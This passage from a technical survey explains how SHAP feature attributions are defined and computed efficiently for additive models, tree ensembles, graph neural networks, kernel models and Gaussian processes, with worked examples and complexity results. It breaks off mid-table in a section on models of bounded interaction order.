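Deliberate manipulation is a stronger objection. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes models that rely only on a sensitive feature for realistic inputs but behave differently on unrealistic ones, so that marginal SHAP gives the feature a value of zero. That value is misleading even as a description of the model, because the model uses the feature for every real person.

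Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature is set to its average.

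Their other test used gene-expression data with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated response to a drug. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to put most of the weight on one gene in a correlated group. Conditional SHAP found more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it shares credit within the group. However, fitting an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, could give marginal SHAP some of the same benefit.

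Researchers still disagree about whether to use conditional SHAP. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice controversial, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the conditional version as standard. Marginal or baseline SHAP seems better for a lender explaining its own model, because an applicant needs to know which of the model's inputs led to the refusal. Conditional SHAP has the stronger case for studying relationships in the data, but the component method can't compute it.

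### Causal value functions

A third option is to set the present features to their values by intervention and let the effects spread to the removed ones. The value of a coalition $S$ is then $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, where $do$ denotes the intervention. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that violates the dummy assumption. A model predicts bicycle rentals as $\beta x_2$, where $x_2$ is the temperature. The season $x_1$ influences the temperature, with $\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid x_1]=\alpha x_1$, and both features have mean zero. Setting the season changes the expected temperature, so the season receives $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ although the model does not use it.

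If the two features were correlated only because of a common cause, setting feature 1 would leave feature 2 unchanged, and feature 1 would receive zero. Whether the dummy assumption holds depends on the causal relationships, not just correlation. We can restore a smaller game by adding to each component's feature set the features that causally influence its members, since intervening on any other feature cannot change the component's value. The method remains fast if these enlarged sets are small.

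Janzing and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model's inputs as separate from the real features, so that an intervention on one input does not change the others. This turns the causal value function into the marginal one. Heskes and colleagues reject the separation because it gives no credit to root causes, such as genetic markers, that act only through other features.

Causal structure can also speed up the calculation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) explains an outcome in a causal graph. If every path from a feature to the outcome passes through features already in the coalition, adding that feature doesn't change the coalition's value. Many coalitions therefore have equal values, and the algorithm takes time proportional to the number of groups of such coalitions. For $d$ features, this number ranges from about $d$, as in a simple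 chain of causes, to $2^d$. The savings are greater for outcomes in the world than for a trained model's predictions, because a prediction depends directly on every feature the model uses and no other feature can block a direct path.

### Probabilities and class labels

Even with a suitable removal rule, the model's output must be a sum. Consider two yes-or-no features and a model with log-odds of

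$$-5+2x_1+4x_2.$$

There is no interaction on this scale. On the probability scale, switching feature 1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.041 when $x_2=0$ and 0.462 when $x_2=1$, so the features interact strongly. If the model outputs the label 1 for probabilities of at least 0.5, the label is 1 only when both features are 1. It equals $x_1x_2$, which is order 2. The baseline SHAP values at $(1,1)$, with $(0,0)$ as the reference point, are:

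| Output explained | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Feature 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 4 | 6 | 33% |
| Probability | 0.251 | 0.473 | 0.724 | 35% |
| Class label | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |

With $p$ continuous features, a logistic regression that uses all of them has order 1 in log-odds and order $p$ in probabilities. Differentiating a smooth function once with respect to each feature gives zero if its order is below $p$. For the probability, it gives a multiple of the $p$th derivative of the logistic curve, which is not identically zero.

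Explaining a model's probabilities instead of its log-odds can make an easy calculation intractable. In log-odds, the marginal SHAP value of a feature in a logistic regression is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP values for the predicted probability is #P-hard, even when the features are independent and uniformly distributed.

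If a model has only main effects in the log-odds, baseline SHAP ranks its features in the same order for log-odds and for probabilities. Suppose feature $i$ raises the log-odds more than feature $j$ does. Adding $i$ to any coalition that contains neither feature then gives higher log-odds, and therefore a higher probability, than adding $j$. Averaging over coalitions preserves this order. A lender with such a model can rank its reasons in log-odds and use the same ranking for probabilities, although the shares differ. Interactions in the log-odds remove this guarantee.

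Computing SHAP values for a class label is hard even with baseline SHAP and a model that has only main effects. Each feature can be treated as having a number of votes equal to the change in log-odds from switching it to the input's value. The label changes when the present features have enough votes, so the game is a weighted majority game. Deng and Papadimitriou showed that computing Shapley values for such games is #P-complete. For tree ensembles, Marzouk and colleagues found that computing SHAP values takes polynomial time when the trees' outputs are added, but is NP-hard when the trees take a majority vote, even for baseline SHAP.

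Logical formulas can have the same problem. Adding the two pieces of "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$)" would give a model of order 2, but "or" caps the sum at 1. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) studies formulas of this kind with any number of pieces. It proves that, under widely believed assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee SHAP values within a chosen percentage of the truth, even if each piece has at most two features and all inputs are equally likely. Permutation sampling can still make the absolute error small, but a small absolute error can be a large percentage of a tiny SHAP value.

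Arenas and colleagues also found a large class of logical models whose SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time when the features are independent. These models are circuits in which the alternatives of every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" use different features. Because at most one alternative can be true, each "or" is equivalent to addition. Dropping either condition makes the problem #P-hard.

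### Components that are hard to average

Marginal SHAP requires averages that can be hard to compute. For independent features, Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing a model's SHAP values is as hard as computing its average output, up to polynomial factors. It is at least as hard because the SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average.

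The other direction uses a neat trick, which is easiest to see as a random choice of coalition. To find feature $i$'s SHAP value, keep each of the other $p-1$ features at its input value with probability $q$, and otherwise draw it from its own distribution. The average output is then

$$A(q)=\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}q^k(1-q)^{p-1-k}\,V_k,$$

where $V_k$ is the total value of all coalitions of $k$ of these features. Computing $A(q)$ for $p$ different values of $q$ gives $p$ linear equations, which determine every $V_k$. We do this once with feature $i$ fixed at its input value and once with it drawn at random. The Shapley weights depend only on coalition size, so the two sets of totals are enough to compute $\phi_i$.

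A low-order model can therefore be intractable if its components are hard to average. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz examined this in *Additive Models Explained* for models with only main effects and independent features. They distinguished inputs with a short fixed list of possible values from whole numbers in a large range and from continuous inputs. The last two gave the same results for SHAP:

| Inputs | Components | SHAP for regression | SHAP for class labels |
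|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of values | Any | Polynomial | #P-complete, but pseudo-polynomial |
| Large range or continuous | Splines | Polynomial | #P-complete |
| Large range or continuous | Neural networks or boosted trees | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The average over a short list of values is a short weighted sum. A spline consists of a few polynomial pieces, whose averages have exact formulas. A deep neural network can be far more complicated, even with a single input, because each layer can fold the input range in half and so double the number of straight pieces in the network's graph. A whole number with 50 binary digits has about $10^{15}$ possible values, and a network can treat those digits as the true-or-false variables of a logical formula. Averaging the network's output then means counting the assignments that satisfy the formula.

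These are worst cases. A one-input network with a single hidden layer of 100 ReLU units has at most 101 straight pieces, so its average is easy to compute if the feature's distribution is simple. The result for boosted trees does not seem to apply to ordinary boosted trees. A tree that splits one feature at thresholds is a step function, and a sum of such trees has at most one more step than the total number of splits. Accordingly, Van den Broeck and colleagues list sums of trees among the models whose SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time when features are independent.

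Baseline SHAP avoids the averaging problem because a main effect contributes $f_i(x_i)-f_i(z_i)$, which takes two evaluations however complicated $f_i$ is. Marginal SHAP with a finite background sample also avoids it, since averaging a main effect over 500 rows takes at most 500 evaluations. The result is exact for that sample but only an estimate for the population. A finite sample does not make conditional SHAP easy, as Van den Broeck and colleagues' result for datasets shows.

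*Additive Models Explained* suggests two other remedies. One is discretization, which divides each input into a limited number of bins and so moves a regression model into the table's first row. Explainable boosting machines already do this during training, so their SHAP values lose no accuracy. But binning the inputs of a trained neural network changes the model, so the SHAP values are exact only for the binned version.

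Rounding the model's coefficients (quantization) allows a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for explaining class labels, meaning one whose running time grows with the size of the numbers rather than with their number of digits. If every component's output is a multiple of 0.01 and the total always lies between −10 and 10, only 2,001 totals are possible. We can then add the features one at a time and track the probability of each total, instead of listing every combination of inputs. However, rounding can change the label of an input close to the decision threshold, and the explanation would then be for a different decision.

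### Large components and dense interactions

Even when every assumption holds and each evaluation is fast, one large component can account for nearly all of the component method's evaluations. The additive property lets the method treat components separately, but it doesn't reduce the number of evaluations a single component needs.

The method can also be slow when a model has many components, even if each one involves few features. With 100 features, a model with every component up to order 4 needs about 64 million component evaluations for one baseline explanation. Hu and Wang therefore recommend the method for models with low order and sparse interactions.

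For a dense model with few features, evaluating the components separately can take more evaluations than the direct method. Ten features with all components up to order 3 require 1,160 component evaluations, compared with 1,024 coalitions for the whole model. With a component for every subset of $p$ features, the count is $3^p$, against $2^p$ for the direct method. Merging small components into larger ones reduces the count, but in this extreme case it leads back to a single component with $p$ features. To do better, an algorithm has to use the internal form of a large component, such as a product of one-feature functions.

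## Trees, graph networks and kernel models

Many models that were not designed as low-order sums are still sums of terms with a known form. A graph neural network's prediction can be a sum of terms that each depend on one neighbourhood of the graph. A tree ensemble is a sum over leaves, and many kernel models are sums of products. The idea behind the component method applies directly to graph networks. For leaves and products, a formula replaces enumerating the $2^{|v|}$ coalitions, so even a component with thousands of features can be tractable.

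### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. It represents each node by a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer updates a node's embedding from its current value and those of its neighbours, so after $\ell$ layers the embedding depends only on nodes at most $\ell$ steps away. A final stage, the readout, turns the embeddings into a prediction.

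*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) treats the nodes as the players. It removes a node by replacing its features with their averages over the graph, and leaves the edges in place. This is baseline SHAP, so the additivity and dummy assumptions both hold. If the readout adds or averages the node embeddings and then applies a linear layer, the prediction is a sum of one component per node, and each component depends only on the nodes in that node's neighbourhood.

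The GraphSHAP-IQ algorithm works with dividends. A set of nodes can have a non-zero dividend only if it fits inside some neighbourhood, so the algorithm runs the network once for each set that fits. In a chain of 30 nodes, for example, 116 sets fit if the network has one layer, 432 if it has two, and 1,600 if it has three. Direct computation would need about 1.07 billion runs in each case.

Molecules have branches and rings, which make the neighbourhoods larger. For one molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 runs. The network had correctly classified this molecule as likely to cause mutations, and the values highlighted its nitrogen dioxide groups, a known cause. In a second molecule, with a benzene ring, the largest positive dividend belonged to the ring's six carbon atoms together, so interactions of order 6 can matter in practice.

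On eight chemical datasets, the algorithm reduced the number of runs by factors of $10^4$ to $10^9$ for one-layer networks, $10^3$ to $10^8$ for two layers and $10^2$ to $10^6$ for three. For graphs with a neighbourhood of more than 23 nodes, the count used is an upper bound. The reduction depends heavily on how densely the nodes are connected. The COX2 and PROTEINS graphs both average about 40 nodes, but the COX2 graphs are a quarter as dense. With one layer, the reduction was by a factor of $10^9$ for COX2 and $10^5$ for PROTEINS.

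The saving also depends on the linear readout. Muschalik and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a small neural network as its readout. It performed about as well as the version with a linear readout, but sets of nodes that fit in no single neighbourhood now had non-zero dividends. As with the conversion from log-odds to probabilities, the nonlinear step means that the output is no longer a sum of terms that each depend on one neighbourhood. The short list of sets is then incomplete, and exact values can require every coalition again. Many other Shapley methods for graph networks implicitly rely on interactions beyond the neighbourhoods being negligible, which may not be true for networks with a nonlinear readout.

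### The leaves of a decision tree

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, such as whether a person's age is below 55. The results lead to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Tree ensembles, such as those built with the XGBoost library, add the outputs of many trees. Each tree is a sum of rules, one per leaf (*Beyond TreeSHAP*, 2024). A rule outputs the leaf's value if the input meets every condition on the path to that leaf, and zero otherwise.

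Treating each leaf of a tree as a separate component makes the components much smaller. A tree of depth 6 has at most six splits on any path, but it can have 63 splits in total, each on a different feature. As a single component, it could have $2^{63}$ coalitions. Its 64 leaves have at most 64 coalitions each, or 4,096 in total.

For baseline SHAP, we can avoid listing even these. Consider a leaf with value $w$, and combine all the conditions on the same feature into one. If both the input $x$ and the reference point $z$ meet a feature's condition, that feature doesn't affect whether a coalition reaches the leaf, so we can ignore it. If neither meets it, no coalition reaches the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing to any feature's SHAP value. Otherwise, let $a$ be the number of features whose conditions only $x$ meets, and $b$ the number whose conditions only $z$ meets. A coalition reaches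 the leaf if it contains all of the $a$ features and none of the $b$ features.

Suppose that only $x$ meets the condition on feature $i$. Adding $i$ then changes the leaf's output, from 0 to $w$, only if $i$ arrives after the other $a-1$ features that must be present and before all $b$ features that must be absent. This happens in $(a-1)!\,b!$ of the $(a+b)!$ possible orders, so

$$\phi_i=w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}.$$

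If only $z$ meets the condition on feature $i$, adding $i$ changes the output from $w$ to 0 when it arrives after all $a$ features and before the other $b-1$. Its share is therefore

$$\phi_i=-w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}.$$

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives an equivalent formula. A leaf is also the kind of rule Ieong and Shoham used to describe games, which requires some players and excludes others.

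A small tree adapted from one of Nadel and Wettenstein's examples illustrates the formula. The input is a person aged 35 with a blood sugar of 60, and the reference point has an age of 60 and a blood sugar of 80. The tree outputs 1 for the person and 2 for the reference point.

| Leaf | Value | Only $x$ meets | Only $z$ meets | Age | Sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| age < 55, sugar ≥ 75 | 4 | age | sugar | 2 | −2 |
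| age < 55, sugar < 75 | 1 | age, sugar | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| age ≥ 55 | 2 | – | age | −2 | 0 |
| SHAP value | | | | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The values sum to −1, as they should. The top leaf affects both attributions even though neither the person nor the reference point reaches it, because the mixed point with age 35 and sugar 80 does.

For each leaf, the computer checks each condition for $x$ and $z$, counts $a$ and $b$, and looks up two coefficients, so the work grows in proportion to the leaf's depth. For a leaf with 20 conditions on different features, this replaces 1,048,576 coalitions with 20 pairs of checks.

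### Trees with large background samples

The simplest way to compute marginal SHAP, which papers on trees often call background SHAP, is to apply the leaf formula to every pair of an input and a background row. This becomes slow for large datasets because $n$ inputs and $m$ background rows give $nm$ pairs. Nadel and Wettenstein's largest test, on the KDD Cup 1999 network-intrusion data, has about 3 million inputs and 4.9 million background rows, or nearly 15 trillion pairs.

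WOODELF avoids processing every pair of input and background rows separately by recording which conditions on a leaf's path each row meets. A path with six conditions allows only 64 patterns, however many rows there are. WOODELF counts the background rows with each pattern, computes the average attribution once for each input pattern, and looks up that result for each input. A path of $D$ conditions has $4^D$ pairs of patterns, but only $3^D$ of them matter, because at least one of the two rows must meet each condition.

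The table compares WOODELF with the algorithm in the SHAP library and with PLTreeShap, an earlier method that also avoids the pairs. $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree and $D$ the depth. The running times are for 100 trees of depth 6 on the KDD Cup data, using one CPU without parallel processing.

| Algorithm | Time grows with | KDD Cup time |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | $nmTLD$ | 8 years (estimated) |
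| PLTreeShap | $mTL+nT3^DD$ | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF | $mTL+nTLD+TL3^DD$ | 162 seconds |

WOODELF took 16 seconds on a graphics processor. Nadel and Wettenstein had to estimate the SHAP library's running time, partly because the library uses at most 100 background rows for this task. If a user supplies more, it uses the first 100 without warning, so its results are exact for a smaller sample than the user may expect.

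The factor $3^D$ is 729 at depth 6 but more than 14 million at depth 15. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this factor to roughly $2^D$ by applying additivity again. If both rows meet the condition on a feature, the leaf does not depend on that feature. The leaf then equals the sum of two others, one requiring the feature to be present and one requiring it to be absent, so its attributions are the sums of theirs and need no separate calculation.

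With trees of depth 12 on a fraud-detection dataset, the new version took less than 2 minutes and the original took 58 minutes. On a machine with 50 GB of memory, the new version handled depths up to 21, while the original failed beyond depth 15. Such depths occur in practice. The paper cites a study of 38 datasets in which the best maximum depth for XGBoost was around 13.

### Products of one-feature functions

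A leaf is a product of conditions that are each worth 0 or 1. A similar formula exists when the factors can be any numbers. Consider a component

$$f_v(x_v)=\prod_{j\in v}g_j(x_j),$$

and let each feature in $v$ arrive at a random time between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Every order is then equally likely, so a feature's average marginal contribution is its Shapley value.

Suppose feature $i$ arrives at time $t$. Its arrival changes its own factor from $g_i(z_i)$ to $g_i(x_i)$. Each other feature $j$ has already arrived with probability $t$, so its factor is $g_j(x_j)$ with probability $t$ and $g_j(z_j)$ with probability $1-t$. Because the arrival times are independent, the average of the product of these factors is the product of their averages. Averaging over $t$ gives

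$$\phi_i=\bigl[g_i(x_i)-g_i(z_i)\bigr]\int_0^1\prod_{j\in v,\,j\neq i}\bigl[t\,g_j(x_j)+(1-t)\,g_j(z_j)\bigr]\,dt.$$

In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) derive this integral from the Shapley weights. They note that it is a special case of a representation of games that Guillermo Owen published in 1972.

The component $x_3x_4x_5$ from the five-feature example provides a check. Features 3 and 5 change from 1 to 2 and feature 4 changes from 1 to 3, so

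$$\phi_3=(2-1)\int_0^1(1+2t)(1+t)\,dt=1+\tfrac32+\tfrac23=\tfrac{19}{6},$$

the same value as before. The integral also reproduces the leaf formula. If only $x$ meets a condition, the factor inside the integral is $t$, and if only $z$ meets it, the factor is $1-t$. The integral of $t^{a-1}(1-t)^b$ from 0 to 1 is $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$.

A computer can find the integral exactly, without multiplying out the product, by evaluating the integrand at a few points. Each of the $|v|-1$ factors is linear in $t$, so the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $|v|-1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature approximates an integral by a weighted sum of the integrand's values at $m$ points. The $m$ points and $m$ weights give $2m$ free numbers, enough to make the sum exact for every polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$. We therefore need $2m-1\ge|v|-1$, and the smallest such $m$ is $\lceil|v|/2\rceil$, half the number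 of features, rounded up.

For $x_3x_4x_5$ this means two points, $t\approx0.211$ and $t\approx0.789$, each with weight 1/2. The integrand for feature 3 is about 1.723 at the first point and 4.610 at the second. Their average is 19/6, or about 3.167.

At each point, we can compute the product of all the factors once, then divide it by each feature's factor in turn. If a factor is zero, we can instead multiply the product of the factors before each feature's factor by the product of those after it. Computing all the SHAP values of the component then takes time proportional to $|v|\times\lceil|v|/2\rceil$. For a product of 20 features, we evaluate 20 factors at 10 points, or 200 factor values, instead of evaluating 1,048,576 coalitions.

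### Path-dependent SHAP

The most widely used value function for tree ensembles is TreeSHAP's path-dependent rule, which differs from the three described so far in this reference. Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced TreeSHAP in 2018, and it can also calculate marginal SHAP values. When a tree splits on a removed feature, the path-dependent rule follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. It needs no background data because the tree already stores these row counts.

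Sarpong and Commey point out that path-dependent and marginal SHAP differ when features are correlated. Path-dependent values can also differ between two trees that make identical predictions. Take the earlier example in which the output is 8 if two features are both "yes" and 0 otherwise, with each "yes" in half of the training rows and both in 40%. One tree asks about feature 1 first, and another asks about feature 2 first. For an input with two "yes" values, the attributions are:

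| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Path-dependent, feature 1 asked first | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Path-dependent, feature 2 asked first | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

In the tree that splits on feature 1 first, 80% of the rows that reach the second split satisfy its condition. If only feature 1 is present, the value is $8\times0.8=6.4$, as in conditional SHAP. If only feature 2 is present, the algorithm follows both branches of the first split, and the value is $8\times0.5=4$, as in marginal SHAP. The path-dependent rule mixes conditional and marginal SHAP in a way that depends on the tree's layout, so two lenders with the same scoring function but different trees could give an applicant different main reasons for a refusal.

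For a given tree, the additive property still works leaf by leaf. Each leaf is again a product. A feature's factor is 1 or 0 when the feature is present, depending on whether $x$ meets its condition, and equals the training share when the feature is removed. In the tree that asks about feature 1 first, the leaf with value 8 gives feature 1

$$8\,(1-0.5)\int_0^1\bigl[t+0.8(1-t)\bigr]\,dt=4\times0.9=3.6.$$

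TreeSHAP takes time proportional to $nTLD^2$ for these values. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) uses polynomial arithmetic to reduce this to $nTLD$. The algorithm is exact on paper, but rounding errors can make its results useless in practice. It stores a polynomial as its values at certain points, and recovering the coefficients from those values magnifies small errors. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) measured errors in Linear TreeShap up to $10^{15}$ times those of their own method, TreeGrad-Shap, which evaluates the integral by quadrature. Checking that the values sum correctly can catch such failures.

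*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) also uses quadrature, but with eight points for every tree. The work per leaf therefore doesn't depend on depth, so the total work grows with $nTL$. Eight points give exact values when no path involves more than 16 different features, which was true of ten of the twelve test models. The other two had paths with up to 18 and 48 different features, but the error was still too small to matter at the precision of the output. The original TreeSHAP, by contrast, became unstable beyond depth 32.

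On a CPU, Quadrature-TreeSHAP was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. On a GPU, it was 1.84 to 6.95 times as fast as GPUTreeSHAP, the existing GPU version. XGBoost has adopted the CPU version as its built-in method, and the SHAP library calls XGBoost's method for path-dependent values, so many users will get the faster algorithm without changing their code.

WOODELF can also compute path-dependent values by using the training shares in place of its pattern counts. On the KDD Cup data, this took 96 seconds on a CPU, compared with 51 minutes for the SHAP library. Marginal SHAP would previously have taken an estimated 8 years, so the path-dependent rule was the only practical choice for such a dataset. WOODELF computes marginal SHAP in 162 seconds. For trees of moderate depth, speed is therefore no longer a good reason to accept attributions that depend on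 the tree's layout.

### Kernel models

A leaf rarely involves more than a few dozen features, but a kernel model can have components that use all of them. Such a model compares the input with each of its $n$ training points and adds up the weighted similarities:

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{n}\alpha_r\,k(x,x^{(r)}).$$

The Gaussian kernel measures similarity by $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x^{(r)}\rVert^2}$, where $\gamma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. This is a product of one factor per feature, $e^{-\gamma(x_j-x_j^{(r)})^2}$, so the model is a sum of $n$ products of order $p$. Explaining each product as a black box would take $n2^p$ evaluations in total, more than explaining the whole model directly.

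In *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025) compute all the attributions in time proportional to $p^2n$. Their algorithm, PKeX-Shapley, removes a feature by replacing its factor with 1, so a coalition's value for one training point is the product of the factors of the features present. The Shapley weights depend only on a coalition's size, so the algorithm needs only the total value of the coalitions of each size.

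Multiplying out a polynomial gives these totals. The component $x_3x_4x_5$ happens to have the right form, because every feature equals 1 at the reference point. The factors of features 4 and 5 are 3 and 2, and

$$(1+3s)(1+2s)=1+5s+6s^2.$$

The coefficients 1, 5 and 6 are the totals for coalitions of zero, one and two of these features. Multiplying them by the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding the results gives feature 3 a SHAP value of $\tfrac13+\tfrac56+2=\tfrac{19}{6}$. A product of 100 features has 100 such coefficients for each feature, compared with $2^{99}$ coalitions.

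Replacing a factor with 1 simplifies the calculation but changes what the attributions measure. A Gaussian factor equals 1 when the input matches the training point on that feature, so removing a feature treats the input as if it matched every training point on it, even though the training points differ from each other. With all features removed, the value is the sum of the weights $\alpha_r$, which may not be the model's output for any input. The attributions therefore explain the difference between the prediction and a number that may mean little to the user, although the paper presents the lack of a background distribution as an advantage.

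QuadraSHAP removes this restriction. It applies the product integral to any sum of products and works for baseline and marginal SHAP, as well as for the rule that replaces factors with 1. For marginal SHAP, it treats each pair of product and background row separately, so it does not require the features to be independent.

The algorithm can also use fewer points than exactness requires. Before starting, it calculates an error bound from the factors and picks enough points to guarantee the accuracy the user requests, apart from rounding error. If the factors change little between $x$ and $z$, the integrand is nearly flat and a few points suffice.

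In a test with 1,000 features, QuadraSHAP took 0.055 seconds per explanation on a CPU, against 79.4 seconds for PKeX-Shapley. With 5,000 features, QuadraSHAP took 0.3 seconds, while PKeX-Shapley did not finish within 300 seconds with 2,000. Both used the rule that replaces factors with 1. QuadraSHAP was run as an approximate method with an error tolerance of $10^{-6}$, but its largest actual error in the CPU tests was below $10^{-9}$.

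### Models that multiply

Other common models are products when their output is expressed on the right scale. A Poisson regression predicts an average count as the exponential of a sum, which is a product of exponentials. The odds from a logistic regression have the same form. So does the relative hazard in a Cox model, which compares a patient's risk at any moment with a baseline risk.

Take the logistic regression used earlier, with log-odds $-5+2x_1+4x_2$. Its odds are $e^{-5}e^{2x_1}e^{4x_2}$. For the input $(1,1)$ and the reference point $(0,0)$, the product integral gives feature 1 a share of

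$$e^{-5}(e^2-1)\,\frac{1+e^4}{2}\approx1.197,$$

and feature 2 receives about 1.515. Feature 1 thus has 44% of the total, compared with 33% for log-odds and 35% for the probability. With $p$ features, the odds have order $p$, just as the probability does. But exact baseline SHAP values for the odds take only about $p^2/2$ factor evaluations, whereas SHAP values for the probability are #P-hard to compute in general.

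The largest test of QuadraSHAP used a Cox model that had 396,065 features and predicted the survival of brain-tumour patients from chemical marks on their DNA. With 30 patients as the background, the exact calculation needed 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per explanation on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of $10^{-6}$ reduced this to 41 to 53 points and 0.36 seconds. These times exclude computing the points and weights, which is done once.

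This test shows how well the method scales, but few users would need it for this model. The logarithm of the relative hazard has only main effects, so on that scale the SHAP values follow directly from the coefficients. The product integral is needed only if the attributions must add up to a difference in the hazard itself. There is more reason to use the method for Poisson regression, because an insurer may want an explanation in terms of expected claims rather than their logarithm.

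### Gaussian processes with every interaction

A model can also have an enormous number of components and still be tractable. A Gaussian process gives an uncertainty with each prediction. One type has a functional ANOVA component for every subset of features. With 100 features, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, components. Each component averages to zero over any of its features, so splitting it equally among them gives the Shapley values, but adding up the shares one by one would take far too long.

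*Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the components. Each component is a weighted sum of products over the training points, and all components of the same order share one scale parameter. The algorithm needs only the total of the products of each order for each training point, which it can obtain from the same kind of polynomial as PKeX-Shapley. It divides the total for order $k$ by $k$ because each component is split equally among its $k$ features. Computing a Shapley value takes time proportional to $np^2$ for $n$ training points and $p$ features.

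With 22 features, the new method took an average of 0.62 seconds per explanation, compared with more than 2,600 seconds for adding up the components directly. With 25 features, the direct method did not finish within five hours, while the new method handled 100 features in a few seconds. The new method also computed the uncertainty of each attribution, which the direct method in this comparison did not. In a model of buildings' energy use, two features had similar average attributions, but one attribution was much less certain, so their ranking was less reliable than the averages alone would suggest.

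The attributions equal marginal SHAP values if the features are independent. If they are dependent, the method in effect explains the model on artificial data in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of the others. The components average to zero only on such data, so exact computation for correlated features requires a different removal rule from marginal SHAP's.

Low order is thus sufficient for polynomial time when the components are easy to evaluate, but it is not necessary. High-order products are also tractable, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. A short formula alone does not make a high-order model tractable. For example, the probability from a logistic regression has a short formula, but the logistic curve, which turns log-odds into a probability, has no comparable rule for averages.

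## When only the highest order of interaction is known

A boosted-tree model whose trees are at most four splits deep has order at most 4, because no leaf depends on more than four features. Someone who can only request predictions from such a model can't evaluate its leaves separately, but may still know the depth limit. Hu and Wang's Theorem 1 then gives exact SHAP values from the order $K$ and the values of some of the coalitions, under the additivity and dummy assumptions.

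The depth limit applies to the columns the trees split on. A split on the debt-to-income ratio uses two features if the explanation treats debt and income separately. The limit also applies only to the sum of the trees' outputs, not to a probability computed from that sum.

With the model fixed, we can write $c(S)$ for the value of a coalition and $\Delta_i(S)=c(S\cup\{i\})-c(S)$ for the marginal contribution of feature $i$.

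### Orders one and two

If $K=1$, feature $i$ affects the model only through its own main effect. By the additive property, its SHAP value is the change in that main effect, which does not depend on which other features are present. Any single marginal contribution $\Delta_i(S)$ therefore equals the SHAP value.

If $K=2$, a component $f_{ij}$ adds one amount to $\Delta_i(S)$ when $j$ is in $S$ and another when it is not. Feature $i$'s share of the component is the average of the two. Choose any coalition $S$ without $i$, and let $S'$ contain all the remaining features except $i$. Every other feature $j$ is then in exactly one of $S$ and $S'$, so one average covers both cases for every pair at once:

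$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[\Delta_i(S)+\Delta_i(S')\bigr].$$

The simplest choice is the empty coalition, for which $S'=N\setminus\{i\}$. Computing the SHAP values of all the features then requires the empty coalition, the full one, each single feature, and each set with one feature missing. That is $2p+2$ coalitions, or 42 for 20 features.

The five-feature model $2x_1+x_1x_2+x_3x_4x_5$ has order 3, so this formula can give wrong values. With the input and reference point used earlier, the formula gives feature 3 a value of $\tfrac12(1+6)=3.5$ if $S$ is empty and $\tfrac12(3+2)=2.5$ if $S=\{4\}$. The exact value is 19/6, or about 3.17. In a model of order 2, every choice of $S$ gives the same value, so different values for different choices of $S$ prove that the order is above 2.

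### Higher orders

The Shapley formula gives equal weight to every coalition size. If $\bar\Delta_m$ is the average of $\Delta_i(S)$ over all coalitions of $m$ features that lack $i$, then

$$\phi_i=\frac1p\sum_{m=0}^{p-1}\bar\Delta_m.$$

In a low-order model, these averages follow a simple pattern. The marginal contribution $\Delta_i(S)$ is the sum of the dividends of all the coalitions made up of $i$ and members of $S$. A given set of $t$ other features lies inside a random coalition of size $m$ with probability

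$$\frac{m(m-1)\cdots(m-t+1)}{(p-1)(p-2)\cdots(p-t)},$$

which is a polynomial of degree $t$ in $m$. A model of order $K$ has no non-zero dividends for more than $K$ features, so $t$ is at most $K-1$. Therefore $\bar\Delta_m$ is a polynomial of degree at most $K-1$, and its values at a few sizes determine all the others.

For feature 3 in the example, the averages are:

| Coalition size $m$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
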